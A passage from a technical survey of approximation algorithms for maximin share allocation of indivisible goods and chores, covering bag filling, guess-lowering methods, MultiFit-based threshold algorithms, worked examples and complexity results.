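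The proof has one case for each way an agent can be served. An agent who leaves in step 2 gets at least half of her current average. That average is at least her maximin share of the remaining goods among the remaining agents, which by the monotonicity lemma is at least her original share.

Now take an agent i who reaches step 3 with k agents remaining, and let a be her average. She values every good at less than a/2. Compare her bundle with that of another agent j. When agent i made her first pick, the good that j would pick second was still available, so she values her first pick at least as highly. The same holds for her second pick and j's third, and so on. Leaving out j's first pick, agent i therefore values j's bundle at no more than her own. If x is the value of her own bundle, each of the other k − 1 bundles is worth less than x + a/2 to her. All k bundles together are worth ka, so

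ka < kx + (k − 1) · a/2,

which gives x > a/2. Since a is at least her original share, she gets more than half of it.

The factor of one half is tight for this algorithm. If two agents divide four goods worth 1 each, the average is 2, so the first agent leaves with one good although her share is 2.

The same argument shows that every agent gets half of her truncated average T, because T never falls when one agent leaves with one good. No algorithm can guarantee a larger fixed fraction of T for every number of agents, because T can be almost twice the share when all agents are identical. To guarantee more than half of the share, an algorithm needs a bound that is lower than T when T is well above the share.

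### Two thirds, from an average that changes

*Approximating Maximin Share Allocations* (Garg, McGlaughlin and Taki, 2019) lowers the bound by removing pairs of goods as well as single ones. Its algorithm first converts the problem so that all agents rank the goods in the same order. With k agents remaining, it rescales each agent's values so that the remaining goods are worth k to her in total. If these goods are split into k bundles, the average bundle is worth 1 to her, so her maximin share of them is at most 1. The algorithm classes a good as high if some agent values it at 2/3 or more, medium if it is not high but some agent values it at 1/3 or more, and low otherwise.

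- If there is a high good, an agent who values it at 2/3 or more takes it and leaves. (The published version uses a maximum matching to serve several agents at once.)
- If there are no high goods but more than k medium ones, the two least valuable medium goods go to an agent who values the lesser one at 1/3 or more. The pair is worth at least 2/3 to her.
- If there are at most k medium goods, the algorithm fills bags. It starts each bag with a medium good as long as there are any, and adds low goods until some agent values the bag at 2/3.

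After every removal in the first two cases, it rescales the values and sorts the goods into high, medium and low again.

The algorithm scales the values to an average of 1, because scaling them to make each share 1 would require knowing the shares. The proof still holds because it never uses the size of the share. When there are more than k medium goods, the two least valuable of them are worth no more than the goods in positions k and k + 1. By the swapping argument from the previous section, an agent can therefore leave with those two goods without lowering anyone else's share.

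Bag filling needs only the total. Before its last good, a bag is worth less than 2/3 to every waiting agent, and the last good is low, so a full bag takes less than 1 from anyone who does not get it. When k′ agents are still waiting, each of them therefore values the remaining goods at k′ or more. At most k′ − 1 medium goods are reserved for later bags, each worth less than 2/3, so the current bag and all the low goods together are worth more than or equal to

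k′ − ⅔(k′ − 1) = (k′ + 2)/3 ≥ 1.

The bag can always reach 2/3.

An example with three identical agents and five goods worth 1 each shows how the bound comes down. The average is 5/3, and two thirds of it is 10/9, which no allocation can give to all three agents. Because there are five medium goods, one agent receives two of them and leaves. Three goods then remain for two agents, so the average falls to 3/2 and two thirds of it is 1. Both agents reach this value when one takes one good and the other takes two.

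Garg and colleagues explain why the method does not go beyond 2/3. For a guarantee of 3/4, medium goods would be worth between 1/4 and 3/4. If there are more than k but at most 2k of them, the two least valuable may not satisfy any agent, while a bag that starts with two more valuable ones may already be worth more than 1 to an agent who has not yet received a bag.

### Three quarters, from a bound that can fail a test

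Garg and Taki solve this problem with a reduction that is safe only if their upper bound on each agent's share is accurate. Their algorithm starts with the average as the bound and measures each agent's values in units of her current bound. With k agents left and the goods sorted as u₁, u₂, …, it first applies the safe reductions, in which an agent who values u₁, the pair {uₖ, uₖ₊₁} or the triple in positions 2k − 1 to 2k + 1 at 3/4 or more takes it and leaves. If none of these applies, it tries the conditional reduction, which uses the pair {u₁, u₂ₖ₊₁}.

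Removing that pair can do harm. If another agent's maximin partition has the two goods in different bundles, she has to merge what is left of those bundles. The merged bundle is worth at least

2 · MMS − v(u₁) − v(u₂ₖ₊₁),

which is enough only if the pair is worth no more than her share. Since the earlier steps failed, u₁ is worth less than 3/4 and u₂ₖ₊₁ less than 1/4, so the pair is worth less than 1. If her bound equals her share, the removal is safe. If the bound is too high, it may not be.

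The algorithm needs the extra pair for its next step, which puts the 2k best remaining goods into k bags, the best with the worst, the second best with the second worst and so on, and then adds the low goods one at a time. If an agent values one of the initial bags at more than 1, its second good is worth less than 3/8 to her, so the first is worth more than 5/8. Because {u₁, u₂ₖ₊₁} did not reach 3/4 for her, every low good is worth less than 1/8. A bag that starts below 3/4 therefore ends below 7/8, and its shortfall below 1 can offset the excess in the bags worth more than 1.

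Let l be the number of bags that start below 3/4 for her. She is sure to get a bundle worth 3/4 if those l bags and all the low goods are together worth at least 7l/8. When the algorithm fills one of these bags, those it has already given away are worth less than 7/8 each to her, and those still waiting are worth less than 3/4 each. The current bag and the remaining low goods are therefore together worth at least 7/8.

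Garg and Taki prove that this inequality always holds when the bound equals the share. Their algorithm does not determine whether the two are equal, so it makes the doubtful removals tentatively and then checks the inequality for every remaining agent who values some bag at more than 1. If it holds for all of them, the removals become final and bag filling succeeds. The inequality can also hold for an agent whose bound is above her share, and she is then guaranteed 3/4 of that higher bound.

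If an agent fails, her bound must be above her share. The algorithm undoes the tentative removals and lowers her bound to the largest of five numbers, each of which marks a point where one of the comparisons could change. One of the five is the combined value of the l bags and the low goods, divided by 7l/8. If her share were above all five, using it as the bound would leave the comparisons as they were, and she would fail the test again, which the theorem rules out. (As printed, the algorithm also resets each bound to the current average after every removal, which could erase an earlier correction. Keeping the lower of the two numbers avoids this.)

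Garg and Taki show that the algorithm needs at most on the order of n³ corrections and takes on the order of nm(n⁴ + log m) steps in total. It is strongly polynomial, meaning that the number of arithmetic steps depends on n and m but not on how many digits the values have. In *Simplification and Improvement of MMS Approximation*, Akrami, Garg and colleagues (2023) later shortened the analysis of the underlying method and gave an instance on which their improved guarantee is tight.

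### Guessing high and lowering the guess

Garg and Taki's corrections depend on the details of their algorithm. A more general method works with any allocation algorithm that, for some fraction α, guarantees at least α times her guess to every agent whose guess is at most her share, whatever the other agents guess. Bag filling has this property for α = 1/2, and Huang and Zhou's algorithm has it for α = 7/9.

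1. Set each agent's guess to an upper bound on her share.
2. Run the algorithm with these guesses.
3. If some agents get nothing, multiply each of their guesses by 1 − ε and start again with all the goods.

An agent gets nothing only if her guess is above her maximin share (MMS), so her new guess is still above (1 − ε) · MMS. Once her guess is at or below her share, she is always served and her guess no longer changes. No guess therefore falls below (1 − ε) · MMS, and when everyone is served, each agent has at least α(1 − ε) times her share.

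The property has to hold for each agent separately. If an algorithm guaranteed success only when all the guesses were correct, an agent with a correct guess could go unserved because another agent's guess was too high, and repeated reductions could then push her guess far below her share.

The number of rounds depends on the starting point. The truncated average T is at most twice the share. Before an agent's r-th reduction, her guess is (1 − ε)ʳ⁻¹ · T and still exceeds her share, so

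(1 − ε)ʳ⁻¹ > 1/2.

With ε = 0.01, this gives r − 1 ≤ 68, so each agent's guess is reduced at most 69 times. Every failed run reduces at least one guess, so n agents need at most 69n + 1 runs. Starting from the plain average can take many more reductions to reach the share, about 4,500 with two agents and goods worth 1 and 10²⁰.

With Huang and Zhou's algorithm in step 2, this guarantees each agent 0.99 × 7/9, or 77 per cent, of their share. An earlier version of their paper, which Gupta and Seetharaman cite as *An FPTAS for 7/9-Approximation to Maximin Share Allocations*, also had an error term. The current version removes it by choosing each reduction more carefully.

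Huang and Zhou start each agent's guess at the average and set her threshold to 7/9 of her guess. They record every bundle that the algorithm tests against her threshold. If she gets nothing, they lower her threshold to the value of the most valuable recorded bundle that fell short of it. Her guess becomes 9/7 of that value.

The new guess is never below her share. If it were, her share would lie strictly between the new guess and the old one. Consider a second run of the algorithm with her share as the guess. Every bundle that fell short before would still fall short, because it is worth at most 7/9 of the new guess, and every bundle that met the old threshold would meet the lower one. All the comparisons would come out the same, so she would again get nothing, which is impossible for an agent whose guess equals her share.

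With three identical agents and goods worth 100, 5, 4 and 3, each agent's maximin share is 5 and the average value per agent is 37⅓, so all thresholds start at about 29. If several agents would accept a bundle, the lowest-numbered one gets it.

| Run | Thresholds of agents 1, 2, 3 | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29, 29, 29 | {100} | nothing | nothing |
| 2 | 29, 8, 8 | {100} | {5, 3} | nothing |
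| 3 | 29, 8, 7 | {100} | nothing | {4, 3} |
| 4 | 29, 7, 7 | {100} | {4, 3} | nothing |
| 5 | 29, 7, 5 | {100} | {4, 3} | {5} |

In the first run, the most valuable bundle that falls short of the threshold is {5, 3}, so the thresholds of agents 2 and 3 drop to 8. After four failed runs, every agent has a bundle worth at least 5. The agents' final guesses are about 37.3, 9 and 6.4, all above the maximin share. Starting from the truncated average of 6 would set every threshold at 4⅔, and the first run would succeed.

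Huang and Zhou prove that O(n⁵m⁴) runs are enough. Their argument for lowering a guess does not use the details of the 7/9 proof, and they suggest it could work for other algorithms with a similar guarantee for each agent.

### Valuations that are not additive

Guessing is especially useful for submodular valuations, where each good adds less value the more the agent already has, because the average is no longer an upper bound on the agent's share. If there are n umbrellas for n agents and an agent wants only one, each bundle in her maximin partition is worth as much to her as all the umbrellas together, so her share is n times the average.

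The share is also harder to approximate for submodular valuations. *Approximation Algorithms for Maximin Fair Division* (Barman and Krishnamurthy, 2017) gives a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a partition whose worst bundle is worth at least a ninth of the share. An allocation algorithm that relied on this estimate would lose most of its guarantee.

Chekuri, Kulkarni and colleagues (2023), in *1/2-Approximate MMS Allocation for Separable Piecewise Linear Concave Valuations*, instead use each agent's value for all the goods as the first guess of that agent's share, and lower the guesses by a fixed factor. Their greedy algorithm guarantees a third of the AnyPrice share, which is at least the maximin share. The result also covers agents with unequal claims.

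The method also works for benchmarks other than the share. *Tight Approximation Algorithms for p-Mean Welfare Under Subadditive Valuations* (2020) uses it to maximise a generalised average of the agents' values. Each agent's estimate again starts at the value of all the goods, and the algorithm multiplies it by 1 − 1/m when the agent is unsatisfied. No estimate falls below 1 − 1/m times the benchmark used in the proof.

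### What each method costs

The step counts in the table are calculated with all hidden constants set to 1. The counts for the first two algorithms also assume a direct implementation that serves one agent at a time.

| Algorithm | Fraction of the share | Steps | 10 agents, 60 goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amanatidis and colleagues | 1/2 | n²m + m² | about 10,000 |
| Garg, McGlaughlin and Taki | 2/3 | n²m + nm log m | about 10,000 |
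| Garg and Taki | 3/4 | nm(n⁴ + log m) | 6 million |
| Huang and Zhou, guesses lowered by 1 per cent | 0.77 | (69n + 1) · n²m | 4 million |
| Huang and Zhou, exact lowering | 7/9 | n⁷m⁵ | 8 × 10¹⁵ |

The 2/3 algorithm takes hardly more computation than the 1/2 algorithm and its proof is only slightly longer, so the main reason to use the 1/2 algorithm is that it is easier to explain to participants. Lowering the guesses by 1 per cent gives a better guarantee than the 3/4 algorithm with a similar amount of computation. The last row is a worst-case bound, and the example above needed only five runs. Still, exact lowering gains an agent less than one per cent of her share, so the fixed factor is better for anyone who needs a firm limit on the running time.

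The 7/9 algorithm is easier to program than the 3/4 algorithm but harder to prove correct. It fits on a page, and the loop that lowers the guesses adds a few lines, whereas the 3/4 algorithm has to undo tentative removals and track five kinds of correction. The proof for 7/9 has many cases, while the proof for 3/4 takes only a few pages.

For very large groups, 7/9 is no longer the best guarantee. *(1 − ε)-MMS Allocations* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that for every fixed ε, a polynomial-time algorithm gives all agents 1 − ε of their shares once the number of agents is large enough. The algorithm can work without numerical values, by asking agents only which of two bundles they prefer. Earlier algorithms of that kind guaranteed half of the share. Uriel Feige and Grinberg had conjectured that the unavoidable loss tends to zero as groups grow, and they independently found a proof.

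However, the groups have to be extremely large. The proved bound on the loss is of order (log log n / log n)^(1/8), where n is the number of agents. If the hidden constant is 1, this drops below 2/9 only when n has about a million digits.

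## Chores: when the share is a makespan

For chores it is easier to work with costs than with negative values. Let cᵢ(j) ≥ 0 be the cost of chore j to agent i, for example in hours. Her maximin share is then

MMSᵢ = min over all partitions (B₁, …, Bₙ) of max { cᵢ(B₁), …, cᵢ(Bₙ) },

the cost of the worst bundle when she divides the chores as evenly as she can. With chores as jobs and bundles as identical machines, this is the optimal makespan. An allocation is an α-MMS allocation, now with α ≥ 1, if no agent's chores cost her more than α times her share.

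An agent can quickly bound her share between L and 2L, where L is the larger of the average bundle cost and the cost of the worst single chore. The share is at least L because some bundle costs at least the average and some bundle contains the worst chore. It is at most 2L because, if she adds the chores one by one to whichever bundle currently costs least, each bundle costs at most the average before its last chore is added, and that chore costs at most L. She doesn't have to set large items aside as she does with goods. For example, if four chores cost 100, 5, 4 and 3 and there are three bundles, the large chore sets the share at 100.

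The hardness proof from 3-Partition also works for chores, with T + 1 in place of T − 1, so the chores share has no FPTAS either unless P = NP.

### Guessing the makespan

The share is at most d exactly when the chores fit into n bins of size d. An agent who could solve this bin-packing problem would find her share by binary search over d. Ordinary approximation algorithms for bin packing are little help, because they may use a few bins too many, and there are only n agents. Hochbaum and Shmoys, in *Using Dual Approximation Algorithms for Scheduling Problems*, moved the error from the number of bins to their size. Their method, published in 1987, never uses more bins than an optimal packing but may overfill each by a fraction ε. They call this a dual approximation. For a guess d, it works as follows:

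1. Call a chore big if it costs more than εd. Divide the range from εd to d into about 1/ε² equal intervals, and round each big chore down to the lower end of its interval.
2. Pack the rounded big chores into as few bins of size d as possible, with a dynamic program over configurations.
3. Restore the original costs. A bin holds at most 1/ε big chores and each gains at most ε²d, so no bin costs more than (1 + ε)d.
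4. Add each small chore to any bin that costs at most d so far, which brings it to at most (1 + ε)d. If there is no such bin, open a new one.

If this needs more than n bins, the share is above d. Either the rounded big chores alone do not fit into n bins of size d, or all n bins already cost more than d when another small chore arrives, so the average cost per bin, and therefore the share, is above d. If n bins are enough, the agent has a partition whose worst bundle costs at most (1 + ε)d. She starts by searching the interval from L to 2L. After k halvings, the interval's width is at most 2⁻ᵏ times her share, so her worst bundle costs at most (1 + ε)(1 + 2⁻ᵏ) times her share. With ε = 0.1 and k = 7, this factor is about 1.109.

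The agent can assign the small chores last, because adding them greedily to a good partition of the big chores keeps the makespan close to optimal. Let B be the optimal makespan for the big chores alone and A the average bundle cost for all chores. The share is at least B and at least A. The agent starts from any partition of the big chores with makespan B and gives each small chore to the cheapest bundle. That bundle costs at most A before it receives the chore, so the final makespan is at most max(B, A + s), where s is the largest cost of a small chore. No such bound holds for goods, as the example with the heap of tiny items showed.

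The scheme runs in time proportional to (m/ε)^(1/ε²), so for ε = 0.1 the running time grows as the hundredth power of the number of chores. The later schemes described under the cost of precision are much faster. Hochbaum and Shmoys also designed two faster algorithms for fixed errors. For an error of 1/5, every big chore costs more than d/5, so a bin of size d holds at most four of them, and simple rules replace the dynamic program. For example, a chore that costs at least 0.6d can share a bin with at most one other big chore, so the algorithm pairs it with the largest one that fits. Each rule packs a bin that is at least as full, chore by chore, as some bin in an optimal packing, so the remaining chores fit in one bin fewer. With k halvings, this algorithm takes on the order of m(k + log m) steps. The algorithm for an error of 1/6 takes about m(kn⁴ + log m).

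### MultiFit

*An Application of Bin-Packing to Multiprocessor Scheduling* (Coffman, Garey and Johnson, 1978) introduced a simpler method, MultiFit. It also searches over bin sizes, but packs the bins with the first-fit decreasing rule, which fills one bin at a time by going through the remaining chores from largest to smallest and adding each one that fits. MultiFit lowers the bin size when all chores fit into n bins and raises it when some are left over.

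Suppose the six numbers 13, 9, 9, 6, 6 and 6 are costs to be divided among three bundles. The average cost per bundle is 16⅓, so the search runs from 17 to 33.

| Bin size | Bundles | Left over |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | {13, 9}, {9, 6, 6}, {6} | none |
| 21 | {13, 6}, {9, 9}, {6, 6} | none |
| 19 | {13, 6}, {9, 9}, {6, 6} | none |
| 18 | {13}, {9, 9}, {6, 6, 6} | none |
| 17 | {13}, {9, 6}, {9, 6} | 6 |

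The search ends at 18, which is the agent's share. MultiFit does worse on Huang and Lu's example, which has four bundles and chores costing 9, 7, 6, 5, 5 and nine times 4. The share is 17, from {9, 4, 4}, {7, 6, 4} and two bundles of {5, 4, 4, 4}. With bin sizes 17, 18 and 19, the rule packs {9, 7}, {6, 5, 5} and two bundles of four 4s, leaving one 4 over. MultiFit therefore ends at 20.

That ratio of 20/17 is the worst possible for four bundles. Coffman and colleagues proved a bound of about 1.22 for any number of bundles, and later papers lowered it to the exact value, 13/11. The longest-first rule, which Ronald Graham analysed in the 1960s, has a worse worst-case ratio for every number of bundles.

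| Bundles | MultiFit, worst case | Longest-first rule, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8/7 (1.143) | 7/6 (1.167) |
| 3 | 15/13 (1.154) | 11/9 (1.222) |
| 4 to 7 | 20/17 (1.176) | 1.250 to 1.286 |
| 8 or more | 13/11 (1.182) | 1.292, rising to 1.333 |

First-fit decreasing can fail with a larger bin after succeeding with a smaller one. Suppose four bundles must hold 17 chores: one that costs 5.1, four that cost 2.75, one that costs 2.5, two that cost 1.2 and nine that cost 1. With bin size 7.5, everything fits exactly. With bin size 7.6, the 2.5 fits beside the 5.1, and the two 1.2s go into other bundles, where each leaves 0.9 unused. Two chores that cost 1 are then left over. This does little harm with one agent, because first-fit decreasing always succeeds once the bin size reaches 13/11 of her share, but it causes trouble when several agents with different costs share the chores.

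### First results for several agents

The study of maximin shares for chores began with Aziz and colleagues. They showed that an MMS allocation may not exist, and proved that one can always keep every agent's cost within 2 − 1/n times her share. Letting the agents take turns, each picking the chore she minds least, is enough for this. Let x be the cost of an agent's bundle and ℓ the cost of her last pick. Without that pick, her bundle costs her no more than anyone else's, so the total is at least x + (n − 1)(x − ℓ). This gives

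x ≤ (total)/n + (1 − 1/n) · ℓ ≤ (2 − 1/n) · MMS,

because both the average and any single chore cost at most her share.

They also gave a PTAS, for a fixed number of agents, that finds an allocation close to the best one for the particular instance. The best allocation has the smallest α such that every agent's cost is at most α times her share. Finding it is also a makespan problem. The PTAS first estimates each agent's share tᵢ with a scheme for identical machines. The problem is then to minimise the makespan when chore j takes time cᵢ(j)/tᵢ on machine i, so the same chore can take different times on different machines. The optimal makespan is the best α, up to the error in the estimates.

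The restriction to a fixed number of agents matters because, with any number of machines of this kind, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a makespan less than 3/2 times the optimum unless P = NP. Research on larger groups has therefore mostly looked for a factor that works for every instance. Barman and Krishnamurthy lowered this factor from 2 − 1/n to (4n − 1)/(3n), which is the worst-case ratio of the longest-first rule for makespan.

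### Filling bundles up to a threshold

An agent can leave with any single good without lowering the others' shares, but an agent who leaves with too little of the chores raises the others' shares, which means more work for them. If three agents share the six chores above and one leaves with only a chore of size 6, the share of the other two rises from 18 to 22. Each departing agent should therefore take as much as she will accept.

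*An Algorithmic Framework for Approximating Maximin Share Allocation of Chores*, by Xin Huang and Pinyan Lu, gives an algorithm for agents with different costs. It first converts the problem so that all agents rank the chores in the same order. Each agent has a threshold, the highest total cost she will accept. The algorithm fills one bundle at a time, going through the remaining chores from largest to smallest and adding a chore whenever some agent without a bundle would still accept the result. One such agent then takes the finished bundle and leaves. If all agents have the same costs and thresholds, this procedure is first-fit decreasing. To convert the allocation back to the original problem, the algorithm goes through the chores from smallest to largest, and the owner of each takes the remaining original chore that costs her least.

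No agent ever exceeds her threshold, so the algorithm can fail only by leaving chores over. Huang and Lu proved that none are left if each threshold is 11/9 of the agent's share. Scale the costs of the agent who gets the last bundle so that her share is 1, and suppose a chore that costs her at most 2/9 is left over. She had no bundle yet while each one was being filled, so the chore would have been added to any bundle that cost her at most 1. Every bundle therefore costs her more than 1, and the n bundles together cost her more than n, which is impossible when her share is 1.

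The proof is longer for chores that cost her more than 2/9. At most four such chores fit in any bundle of her maximin partition. Huang and Lu transform that partition into the algorithm's bundles one at a time by swapping chores. Most swaps replace a chore in a later bundle with one that costs no more. Some replace a chore with two smaller ones, which can increase the bundle's cost, but the proof shows that this happens to each bundle at most once.

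An approximation scheme could supply the thresholds for a guarantee of 11/9 + ε, but at the enormous cost described earlier. An obvious alternative is for each agent to run MultiFit on her own costs and use the bin size it finds. Huang and Lu show that this can fail. In their example, four agents share 17 chores:

| | 1 chore | 4 chores | 1 chore | 2 chores | 9 chores | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
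| Agents 1 to 3 | 5.1 | 2.75 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 1 | 7.5 |
| Agent 4 | 5.1 | 2.75 | 2.4 | 2 | 5/6 | 7.5 |

First-fit decreasing with bin size 7.5 packs all the chores when it uses any one agent's costs. When the agents share the chores, agent 4 accepts the first and sixth together because they cost it 5.1 + 2.4 = 7.5. The same bundle costs each of the other agents 7.6, so they are left with the same result as first-fit decreasing with bin size 7.6, and nobody accepts the last two chores.

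Their polynomial-time algorithm replaces MultiFit by a test that does not have this defect. To test a number s, an agent looks only at the chores that cost her more than s/4:

1. She gives each chore that costs more than s/2 a bundle of its own.
2. She goes through these bundles from the cheapest to the costliest, adding to each the largest remaining chore that keeps it within s.
3. She packs what is left into the other bundles by first-fit decreasing, with bin size 5s/4.

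The answer is "yes" if everything fits. Every s at or above her share gets a "yes", so a binary search starting from L finds an s that gets a "yes" and is at most her share. Huang and Lu prove that thresholds of 5s/4 leave no chore unassigned, so no agent's cost exceeds 5/4 of her share. For integer costs with a constant number of digits, the algorithm takes on the order of nm log m + n² steps.

In the example, every agent finds s = 7.5 and accepts a bundle costing up to 9.375. The bundles then cost 9.05, 9.25, 8.7 and 3, measured by the costs of agents 1 to 3. The thresholds limit each agent's burden but do not even out the burdens, so the last agent can receive a much smaller one.

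### Inheriting the ratio of MultiFit

Huang and Lu proved an upper bound of 11/9 and a lower bound of 20/17 on the worst-case ratio of their threshold algorithm, the same bounds that Coffman and colleagues had found for MultiFit four decades earlier. Huang and Segal-Halevi (2023), in *A Reduction from Chores Allocation to Job Scheduling*, explained the match by proving that, for every number of agents, the threshold algorithm has exactly the same worst-case ratio as first-fit decreasing. A 13/11-MMS allocation of chores therefore always exists, and the ratio improves to 20/17 for four to seven agents and 15/13 for three. The algorithm cannot guarantee better ratios, because job scheduling is the special case in which all agents have identical costs.

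The proof derives a failure of first-fit decreasing from a failure of the threshold algorithm. Suppose a chore is left over, and measure every bundle by the costs of the agent who received the last one. Because she was always among the agents who could accept a chore, each bundle is at least as large as the one first-fit decreasing would have packed for her from the same chores, when bundles are compared by their largest chores first. Some bundles may exceed her threshold, however, because they cost other agents less.

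The proof then removes chores and bundles that are irrelevant to the failure, after which each remaining bundle is within her threshold if its last chore is left out. It shrinks these last chores one by one until first-fit decreasing could have produced every bundle. The leftover chore still does not fit, and her share has not increased. If her threshold was 13/11 of her share, this contradicts the known bound for MultiFit.

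In the example with 17 chores, the first bundle has cost 7.6 for agents 1 to 3, which is 0.1 above the threshold. Shrinking the chore of cost 2.5 to 2.4 lowers the bundle's cost to 7.5. First-fit decreasing with bin size 7.5 then produces the same four bundles on the changed list and leaves over the same two chores. The difficult part of the proof is showing that shrinking a chore does not change the earlier bundles, and this step needs thresholds of at least 8/7 of the share.

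The theorem also gives a fast algorithm when the costs are integers. Each agent's starting threshold is the bin size that MultiFit finds on her own costs, which is at least her share and at most 13/11 of it. If the threshold algorithm leaves chores unassigned, the agent who received the last bundle has a threshold below 13/11 of her share. She searches for a new one at least 1 + ε times as high, much as guesses are lowered for goods, and the algorithm starts again. No agent's threshold ends above (1 + ε) · 13/11 of her share, and with ε = 0.01 each agent raises hers at most 17 times. The total time is on the order of n²m log(V)/ε, where V is an agent's largest possible total cost. This is polynomial in 1/ε, although the share has no FPTAS, because the algorithm never computes the share to within a factor of 1 + ε.

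Whether a polynomial-time algorithm can reach exactly 13/11 for every number of agents is connected to the fact that first-fit decreasing can succeed with one bin size and fail with a larger one. For three agents, Huang and Segal-Halevi show that no larger bin fails once a bin of at least 10/9 of the share has worked, which gives exactly 15/13 in polynomial time. They conjecture that the same holds for any number of agents with 8/7 in place of 10/9. All the exceptions they know are close to the share, such as a bin of 7.6 when the share is 7.5. If the conjecture is true, the algorithm above reaches 13/11 with ε of about 0.034.

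The threshold algorithm does better when costs have a special structure. In *Improved Maximin Share Approximations for Chores by Bin Packing*, Jugal Garg and the same two researchers prove that it finds an exact MMS allocation for factored costs, such as 1, 5, 10 and 50. The whole procedure takes polynomial time because the shares are easy to compute for these costs. When each agent has only two different costs, which may differ between agents, the algorithm gives every agent at most 15/13 of her share. The researchers also show that the chores can always be divided among n agents so that each bears at most her share for ⌊9n/11⌋ agents, which is nine agents when n is 11.

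### How far the parallel with goods goes

| | Goods | Chores |
|---|---|---|
| Quick bound within a factor of 2 | truncated average, from above | larger of average and worst chore, from below |
| Small items added last | can lose at least 5 per cent | lose at most one small item |
| One agent leaves with one item | shares of the others never get worse | shares of the others can get worse |
| Longest-first rule, identical agents | (3n − 1)/(4n − 2) | (4n − 1)/(3n) |
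| Barman and Krishnamurthy's algorithm, different agents | 2n/(3n − 1) | (4n − 1)/(3n) |
| Best guarantee for every n | 7/9 | 13/11 |
| No guarantee possible beyond | 20/21 | 31/30 |

The two rows on longest-first and Barman and Krishnamurthy's algorithm show the most telling difference between chores and goods. For chores, the algorithm's guarantee is the same when agents differ as it is in plain scheduling. For goods, differences between agents lower the guarantee from about 3/4 to about 2/3 for large n. Huang and Segal-Halevi's theorem, which carries a scheduling ratio over to chores, fits the same pattern, and nobody has found a comparable theorem for goods. Huang and Zhou also identify the explicit use of bin packing and scheduling algorithms as a feature of the work on chores.

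Ezra and Garbuz proved the lower bound of 31/30 with a four-agent instance, improving on the 44/43 that Feige, Sapir and Tauber had found with three agents. The smallest factor that can be guaranteed for chores with any number of agents is therefore between 1.033 and 1.182.

Lin and colleagues proved in November 2026 that for every fixed ε, a polynomial-time algorithm finds a (1 + ε)-MMS allocation of chores once there are enough agents. The algorithm turns the chores into goods. It first uses Hochbaum and Shmoys's scheme to find each agent a partition whose bundles each cost her at most about 1 after scaling. It then merges small chores, moves some between bundles and adds dummy chores that cost nothing, until every bundle in every agent's partition has the same number of items. Each item then becomes a good worth 2 minus its cost.

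A bundle of K items that costs 1 is worth 2K − 1, so each agent's share of these goods is close to 2K − 1. With enough agents, the algorithm for goods gives everyone more than 2K − 2. No item is worth more than 2, so each agent gets at least K items. There are only Kn items, so each agent gets exactly K, and a value close to 2K − 1 means a cost close to 1. The approximation for the goods has to be about K times more precise than the one wanted for the chores.

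The conversion makes the proved rate slower than for goods. The excess over the share is at most of order (log log n / log n)^(1/24), compared with an exponent of 1/8 for goods. If the hidden constant is 1, the guarantee improves on 13/11 only when n, the number of agents, has at least about 10¹⁹ digits.

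## Checking and deciding exact MMS allocations

The allocation algorithms guarantee each person a fraction of her maximin share for every list of items. A particular group may do better, since most lists allow an allocation that gives everyone her full share. To find out whether its list is one of them, the group faces four tasks of different difficulty.

| Task | Complexity | When all agents are identical |
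|---|---|---|
| Decide whether one agent's share is at least k | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Check that a given allocation meets every share | co-NP-complete | co-NP-complete |
| Find an MMS allocation | strongly NP-hard | strongly NP-hard |
| Decide whether an MMS allocation exists | Δ₂ᵖ-complete | the answer is always yes |

### Checking an allocation

An allocation is not an MMS allocation if some agent could divide the items into n bundles, each worth more to her than the one she received. Such a partition is a short proof that the allocation fails, so checking whether an allocation is MMS belongs to co-NP, the class of questions whose "no" answers have short proofs. The hardest questions in this class are called co-NP-complete. A polynomial-time algorithm for any of them would imply P = NP, because swapping its "yes" and "no" answers would solve an NP-complete problem.

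Gupta and Seetharaman prove that checking whether a given allocation is MMS is co-NP-complete, by a reduction from Partition. Given a list of integers with total 2T, the reduction creates a good worth 2w to agent 1 for each integer w, and two more goods worth 2T − 1 and 1 to her. Agents 2 and 3 value everything at zero, so any bundle satisfies them. The allocation to check gives agent 1 only the good worth 2T − 1.

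The goods are worth 6T to her in total, so her share is at most 2T. If the list splits evenly, she can make three bundles worth 2T each by putting the two extra goods together, and the allocation leaves her one short of her share. Conversely, if her share is 2T, all three bundles of her maximin partition are worth exactly 2T. The good worth 2T − 1 must then be in the same bundle as the good worth 1, because every other value is even, so the other two bundles split the list evenly. The allocation therefore meets every share exactly when the list does not split evenly.

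A variant of this reduction shows that checking is hard even for two identical agents. It keeps the goods worth 2w, which now total 4T, and adds two goods worth 2T − 1 each. The allocation to check gives one agent the two added goods, worth 4T − 2, and the other agent the rest, worth 4T. If the list splits evenly, another allocation gives both agents 4T − 1, so this one is not MMS. Otherwise no partition has a worst bundle worth more than 4T − 2, so the allocation is MMS. For example, the list 3, 3, 3, 1 does not split evenly. Its goods are worth 6, 6, 6, 2, 9 and 9, and the allocation {9, 9}, {6, 6, 6, 2} gives both agents at least their share of 18.

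Checking whether an allocation is MMS is hard only because computing the shares is hard. Given the shares, one adds up the values in each of the n bundles and compares each total with the share of the agent who receives it. Checking is therefore easy for valuations whose shares are easy to compute, such as factored ones.

### Finding an allocation

Finding an MMS allocation is strongly NP-hard even when agents are identical, because the value of its worst bundle is then the maximin share, which is itself strongly NP-hard to compute. Aziz and colleagues proved hardness this way. Identical agents always have an MMS allocation, so the proof does not show whether deciding existence is hard.

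An algorithm that finds an MMS allocation whenever one exists also decides whether one exists. Gupta and Seetharaman note that no general way is known to turn a decision algorithm into one that finds an allocation. The usual method would assign one item at a time, asking whether a solution exists in which agent 1 gets the first item, then the second, and so on. This works if each agent's threshold is part of the question, but if the question is only whether an MMS allocation exists, assigning an item changes the list of items to be divided and therefore the shares.

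### Deciding with an oracle

Nobody knows how to check quickly whether an allocation is MMS, so an MMS allocation does not serve as a short proof that one exists. Bouveret and Lemaître showed that the existence question is in the class Σ₂ᵖ, which covers questions of the form "is there an allocation such that no partition shows it to be unfair?", but they left its exact complexity open.

Lonc and Truszczynski (2019), in *Maximin share allocations on cycles*, lowered this upper bound to Δ₂ᵖ. This class contains the yes-or-no questions that a polynomial-time algorithm can answer with an NP oracle, a hypothetical device that answers any question in NP in a single step. The algorithm's queries to the oracle can be adaptive, meaning that each may depend on earlier answers. Δ₂ᵖ includes all of NP and co-NP.

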